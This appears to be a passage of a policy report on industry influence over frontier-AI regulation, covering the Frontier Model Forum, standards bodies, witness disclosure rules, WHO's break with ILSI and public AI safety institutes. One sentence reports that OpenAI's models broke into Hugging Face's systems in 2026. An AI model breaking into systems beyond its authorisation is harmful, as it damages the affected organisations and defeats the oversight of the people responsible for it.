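There is some evidence of the neglected harms. Chalkidis and Søgaard describe a study in which doctors who regularly used AI to examine patients' bowels became worse at doing so without it. In another study, of 52 novice programmers, those who had AI help understood the code less well than those who did not. The studies are small or short, and Chalkidis and Søgaard acknowledge that nobody knows how common AI addiction is. Companies have not ignored the subject entirely. OpenAI collaborated on one of the cited studies, which followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and linked heavier use to loneliness.

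Keyword counts can miss discussions that use other words, and they show where attention went but not why. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons, which they say rest heavily on their own perception. One is that academics follow the industry's interests. Another is that companies concentrate on harms the law already regulates. If the second is right, the influence runs partly from law to industry. Companies have also tested for discrimination throughout, so a lack of industry interest in measuring it can't explain its absence from SB 53.

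### Does fear win regulation?

David Sacks took the opposite view of what the companies want when he accused Anthropic of using fear to capture regulators. Dickinson makes a scholarly version of the argument, in which Anthropic could sincerely believe its warnings and still gain from the resulting laws. He finds that people first marveled at inventions from the printing press to the elevator and video games, then feared them, then passed laws against them. Like Stigler, he expects established firms to shape such laws to their own advantage.

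The two charges predict different behaviour. Companies that use safety work to avoid binding rules should oppose strong bills, while companies that want rules to keep out competitors should support them. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, notes that much of the industry fought the bill even though it covered only a narrow class of models and government had already let industry expertise lead its work on AI safety. That favours the first charge. Anthropic's support for SB 53 fits the second a little better, though that law exempts smaller developers from its main duties.

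Research on catastrophic AI risk began long before AI companies could benefit from regulation. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that could design better machines, and the need to control them. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the subject to a wide audience, and Sam Altman recommended it on his blog ten months before OpenAI's launch. The warnings therefore influenced some founders before they could use them to lobby legislators. Critics have a better case against donors, because a few wealthy people, including Jaan Tallinn, paid for much of the early research. But research on algorithmic bias also began independently of the companies, so this history can't explain why the frontier AI laws cover catastrophic risk but not bias.

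The events of 2026 have made it harder to dismiss the listed dangers as invented. Mythos found far more software flaws than earlier models had, and OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had thought the European list neglected risks with better evidence. The Trump administration renamed the government's AI Safety Institute in June 2025, and its commerce secretary complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation. Less than a year later, the administration was planning to have the same body review models, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration’s AI doomer moment*, and the National Security Agency was using an advanced model to find flaws in Microsoft's products. Officials had strong political reasons to play down the warnings, but the evidence persuaded them to change course. These incidents justify covering cyberattacks and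 loss of control in a law, but they have no bearing on whether the law should leave out discrimination or mental health.

All three states with frontier laws have also legislated on everyday harms from AI, which counts against the idea that concern about catastrophe crowds out everything else. Newsom signed SB 243, the companion chatbot law, two weeks after SB 53. New York's chatbot law took effect in November 2025, a month before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, and Illinois had its rule on employers before it passed its frontier law. Companies fight bills on everyday harms as well. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots that technology trade groups had opposed.

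The Forum probably affects the scope of these laws most by making some risks easier to regulate than others. A legislator who wants to require testing for biological risks can cite methods and thresholds published by the Forum and its members. There is nothing comparable for deskilling, just as the private list of chemical limits had no entry for some of the substances OSHA left out in 1989.

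## What rules limit this influence, and do they work?

No law governs which dangers the Frontier Model Forum studies, and few people would want one. The existing safeguards apply later, when a private committee votes on a standard, a witness testifies before Congress, or a public body decides whom to consult. Legislators and standards bodies designed most of them for older industries, and some do not apply to the Forum.

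### Balance and appeals in standards committees

American standards bodies that want accreditation from ANSI must keep their committees balanced. According to ANSI (2025), this usually means that no single interest category, such as producers or users, has more than a third of the seats on a committee writing a safety standard, or a majority on any other committee. On a committee of 30, producers could therefore hold up to 10 seats if the standard concerns safety and up to 15 if it does not.

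The standards body chooses the categories to suit the subject. If a committee on AI counted model developers, cloud providers and software firms as three categories, companies could fill all 30 seats without any category exceeding a third. ANSI would probably notice such a lopsided committee, since its reviewers may ask for evidence that the standards body sought out other participants (ANSI, 2021). Milder imbalances are easier to miss. Nobody has to test whether one group dominates a committee unless someone with a direct and material interest complains in writing, and a consumer group can complain only if it has somebody following the work.

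ANSI also counts an organisation as a participant's sponsor only if it pays specifically for that person's standards work. A consultant who advises a developer on other matters would therefore have no sponsor, but might still be reluctant to vote against a client.

People who object to a standard can appeal to the body that wrote it and then to ANSI, mainly on the grounds that the body didn't follow its own procedures. A dispute over electrical wiring suggests that an appeal may achieve little. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose electrical code many American governments adopt as law, considered allowing plastic conduit, the tubing that protects wires in buildings. Allied Tube, the largest maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change. It failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic conduit appealed, and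 the association ruled that the steel companies had circumvented its rules but not broken them.

The plastic-conduit company did better in court. A jury awarded it $3.8 million, which antitrust law tripled, and the Supreme Court ruled against Allied Tube in 1988. Companies probably fear such a lawsuit more than an internal appeal. But antitrust law protects competition, so it offers little help when every producer is content with a weak standard. The oil industry's "lowest common denominator" standards were an example. ANSI had accredited the American Petroleum Institute's standards programme long before the Deepwater Horizon blowout.

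### Paid participants in Europe

The EU has tried to deal with the cost of taking part in standards-setting. Regulation 1025/2012 requires the European standards organisations to encourage participation by small firms, consumers, environmental groups and social interests. It also allows the Commission to fund one European organisation for each group: Small Business Standards for small firms, ANEC for consumers, ECOS for environmental groups and the European Trade Union Confederation for social interests. The regulation lets national governments and the European Parliament formally object to a harmonised standard if they think it does not meet the legal requirements it is meant to cover.

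The money has had some effect on the committee writing Europe's AI standards, where representatives of small businesses and trade unions lead working groups. That gives them more say over the drafts than their numbers would suggest. But the funded bodies cannot vote, and each has to spread a small staff across many industries. Nobody seems to have measured how often they change a text, so there is better evidence of their presence than of their influence. American law has no equivalent scheme, and the volunteers who work on INCITS 594, the planned American standard for managing frontier AI risks, must rely on an employer or their own money.

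### Access to standards that have become law

People who must obey a private standard have sometimes had to buy a copy first. Public.Resource.Org, an American nonprofit that posts legal documents online, challenged this in courts in Washington and Luxembourg. In September 2023, a US federal appeals court ruled that the nonprofit's noncommercial posting of standards written by ASTM and two other organizations was fair use where governments had incorporated those standards into law by reference. The court did not decide whether such standards keep their copyright.

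In March 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that the public interest in seeing them outweighed the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Commission had cited those interests when it refused to release four standards, three of them on toys. The ruling should help anyone who wants to read Europe's future AI standards, once the Commission has published references to them in the EU's Official Journal.

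Under both rulings, committee drafts, minutes and membership lists can stay private, which is why Corporate Europe Observatory had to search LinkedIn to find out who sat on the European AI committee. The American ruling also concerned standards named in a law. California's SB 53 refers to "national standards" without naming any, so INCITS could probably keep charging for INCITS 594 even if developers cited it to the state attorney general.

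### What witnesses must disclose

The House of Representatives requires witnesses from outside government to fill in a "Truth in Testimony" form. Under the rule, as reproduced on a witness's form (Hannum, 2021), they must disclose federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, that relate to the hearing and that they or their organisation received in the past 36 months. They must also say whether they are a fiduciary, such as a director, officer or adviser, of any organisation with an interest in the subject. The House added that requirement in January 2021, according to Responsible Statecraft (2021), an online magazine on foreign policy.

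The form has no general question about corporate money. *Truth-in-Testimony Disclosure Form* (Ramzanali, 2025) shows the version that the House Energy and Commerce Committee used in June 2025, which follows the rule closely. A professor testifying about AI safety would have to list a $20,000 federal grant for AI research, but she would not need to mention $500,000 that an AI company had given her laboratory unless she also advised the company or held a similar position there.

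Witnesses do not always disclose even the funding the rule covers. In May 2019, four think-tank experts testified to a House committee about China's influence in Europe. According to the Investigative Reporting Workshop, three of the think tanks had received money from European governments that seemed to have a stake in the subject, but one of their three witnesses did not report it. *Foreign Influence at the Witness Table?*, a report by the watchdog group POGO, found that no Atlantic Council witness had listed a federal grant or contract on the disclosure forms, although the council's annual report named six US government offices as major donors. Some of those grants may have been unrelated to the hearings, and witnesses did not have to list unrelated grants.

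Withholding the information from a committee is a federal crime, but indictments rarely mention the forms, according to Responsible Statecraft. The journal describes one that did, which alleged that a Korea specialist had testified three times between 2016 and 2022 without revealing that she was acting as a foreign agent.

When Meserole, the Forum's director, testified to the House in June 2026, he described the Forum as industry-supported, which the rule did not require. As an officer of an organization with an interest in the hearing, he would have had to name the Forum on the form, but not the six companies that fund it or what each pays. The rule applies only to the House, so it would not have covered the Senate hearings on AI that Leach studied.

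### The World Health Organization and ILSI

Public bodies rarely cut ties with industry-funded nonprofits, but the World Health Organization (WHO) did so with the International Life Sciences Institute, whose Chinese branch moved its obesity work towards exercise. WHO can grant outside bodies, including business associations, "official relations", a status that the International Federation on Ageing describes as a privilege for groups that have worked with WHO over a sustained period.

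WHO acted against ILSI twice. In January 2006, its executive board barred ILSI from helping to set food and water standards because ILSI's members had a financial stake in them, according to *Industry Association Barred from Influencing International Health Standards* (2006) by NRDC, an environmental group that had led the campaign for the ban. PR Watch's *WHO Rejects Corporate-Funded Research Institute* reports that companies provided 60% of ILSI's budget. ILSI nevertheless kept its official relations with WHO and worked with it on other projects for nine more years.

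WHO's official relations with ILSI ended in 2015 over a reported tobacco link and ILSI's handling of it, a narrower cause than critics of the food industry sometimes suggest. WHO's *Reports of committees of the Executive Board* (2015) records that, after one member raised questions, a committee looked at a company that belonged to an ILSI branch and whose owner reportedly made and sold tobacco. ILSI's trustees had banned tobacco companies and their affiliates on 17 January, ten days before the committee met. The committee complained that ILSI had "not been fully transparent", because it acted only after WHO circulated the review papers, and that nobody could yet verify the change. It recommended ending the relationship, although it accepted that the collaboration "had proved beneficial".

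Corporate funding alone did not disqualify any organisation. The committee reviewed the work of 57 organisations and recommended keeping 56, including CropLife International, which represents pesticide makers. It also recommended admitting a global alliance of medical technology trade associations. *Nongovernmental organizations* (2005) records similar questions from WHO's board, which asked whether two food industry associations made profits or had links to tobacco.

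WHO adopted broader rules in 2016. It must now assess the risks before working with any outside body, and it publishes a register of those it works with. If a company's money or role in decisions gives it enough influence over a nonprofit, WHO can treat the nonprofit as part of the private sector. Company influence is a better test than legal form, because a company can fund a charity as easily as a trade association.

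The WHO case is some evidence that such rules can change behaviour, since ILSI rewrote its bylaws within weeks to save its status. U.S. Right to Know (2018) published an account in which ILSI said its North American branch had also changed its bylaws. But losing official relations did not stop ILSI from working with national governments, and the 2015 decision did not keep people connected with it out of WHO's expert work. In May 2016 a joint expert meeting of WHO and the UN's food agency reviewed the weedkiller glyphosate. Its chairman was also the unpaid vice-president of ILSI's European branch. He may have been an excellent choice, but the rule for organisations did not settle whether he should serve.

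### Can public institutes replace industry's expertise?

Disclosure helps officials discount advice, but they still need another source of it. For frontier AI, the main public alternatives in Britain and the United States are the AI Security Institute and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently.

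| | American centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | £66 million |
| Technical staff | A small group, after recent departures | More than 100 |
| Leadership | No permanent head | A director, inside a government ministry |
| Publication | Stopped publishing test results in 2026 | Publishes research and trend reports |
| Power to demand a company's model | None | None |

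The American centre's budget is only about a third more than OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in a single quarter of 2026. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI work and set aside $10 million of it for the centre, according to a letter from U.S. House members (2026). In January the White House science director, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the centre could use more resources (FedScoop, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thought it needed close to $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. The administration's plan for the 2027 financial year would raise the budget to $28 million from $11 million, a slightly higher starting figure than the one in the House letter (NIST, 2026).

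The centre's leadership has also been unstable. In April 2026 the government hired a director and dismissed him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two former officials who said the White House had recently asked the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear politicians could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it influence and money. Both could happen, and without a permanent head the centre is poorly placed to resist pressure.

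The president ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to run secret tests of models' hacking abilities. In June, after that order, newspapers reported that the centre had been told to stop publishing. Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let it publish where possible, arguing that its findings help other researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models. The NSA has far more expertise in hacking than the centre, and publishing some results would help attackers. But outside researchers can't use secret tests to check what companies tell Congress.

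Congress may give the centre a more secure legal basis. On 25 June, the House Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to write it into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Brooks Pierce's *The Evolving Federal Landscape on Artificial Intelligence* describes a separate draft law from the same month that would have the centre license the private organisations that verify AI developers' safety. The centre would struggle to do that well on its present budget.

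Britain's AI Security Institute is a more serious counterweight. Its parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026), says the institute has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models. The institute recruits from companies, universities and nonprofits, and its advisers include Yoshua Bengio. It also looks beyond the chemical, biological and cyber threats in the Forum's mission statement, and has run large experiments on how well chatbots persuade people, a subject much closer to everyday use.

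The institute still depends on companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri's *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) notes that it has no legal power to make them share unreleased models. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the British testers until American agencies had reviewed them. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the administration wanted to be sure the systems were secure first. It reversed the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), and Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days.

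American officials caused that interruption, but it wasn't the only one. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counted it as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* describes Prime Minister Andy Burnham facing questions in Parliament after the Financial Times reported that the company had withheld its latest model. An institute that can lose access so easily has a reason to stay on good terms with the companies, which could make it slower to publish results that embarrass them.

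Open-weight models are different because anyone can download them, so the institute needed no company's permission to test them. It compared the hacking skills of two leading open models with those of closed ones and found that the open models were four to seven months behind. For the most advanced models, the EU's AI Office is in a stronger legal position than the institute, since it can evaluate them without the developer's agreement.

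The institute has other ties to the AI industry. It grew out of a 2023 meeting between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, and its parent ministry is also responsible for attracting AI investment to Britain. Parliament has had trouble questioning the institute. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained in September that a meeting it had requested in July had not been confirmed until that week. The institute's ties to industry are weaker than the Forum's, because companies neither fund it nor appoint its leaders.

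### How the rules apply to the Forum

| Safeguard | Does it reach the Forum? | What the Forum does now |
|---|---|---|
| ANSI balance and appeals | Only in accredited projects such as INCITS 594 | Invites comments on some documents but need not answer them |
| EU-funded participation | No, its reports are not European standards | Holds working groups with outside experts |
| Access to standards that are law | No, no law names its reports | Publishes its briefs and technical reports free |
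| Truth in Testimony | Yes, in House hearings | Says that industry supports it |
| WHO's test of company influence | No, WHO's rules cover only WHO | Would probably fail it |

The Forum already meets the openness rules that are easy for it to follow. It is weakest on control, because the companies that fund it also choose its board. Under WHO's rules, officials could still work with the Forum, but they would probably treat it as an industry body.

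The closest American rule is the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which requires agencies to balance the membership of the outside committees that advise them and to open most meetings to the public. It applies to groups that an agency sets up or manages, or uses in a similar way, so it doesn't cover a written comment from the Forum to NIST or a talk at a NIST workshop.

### What stricter rules would cost

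NIST's own rules for writing American National Standards (NIST, 2025) would let government staff run the process instead of an industry committee, but the process is slow. It begins with a 30-day notice, and if someone asks to discuss the proposal, NIST has another 30 days to reply. NIST must also allow at least 60 days for comments on the draft if an interested party in another World Trade Organization member country requests it. One after another, these steps take four months, not counting the time to write the text, vote on it and answer objections. The Forum can publish a report as soon as its members agree. Speed matters more than balance for a warning about a new way of bypassing safeguards, but a threshold that a law might adopt can usually wait four months.

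Excluding people with company ties would also mean losing expertise, as the European Commission told the Ombudsman. A very strict rule could hurt public institutes too, since the British one hires people from the companies whose models it tests.

Free access threatens standards bodies that fund their work by selling documents. The American appeals court was unconvinced by this objection because the standards bodies had produced no economic analysis of harm, even though Public.Resource.Org had been posting their standards for fifteen years. Adding corporate funders to the House form would be a smaller burden, since witnesses already list their government funding. Some donors might stop funding research if witnesses had to name them, and some listeners would dismiss sound evidence because of who paid for it, but disclosure would at least let members of Congress ask about the grants.

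Between 2006 and 2015, WHO let ILSI share what it knew but gave it no part in setting limits on its members' products. An agency could treat the Forum the same way, using its test data and methods but having people with no stake in the outcome decide how much risk is acceptable.
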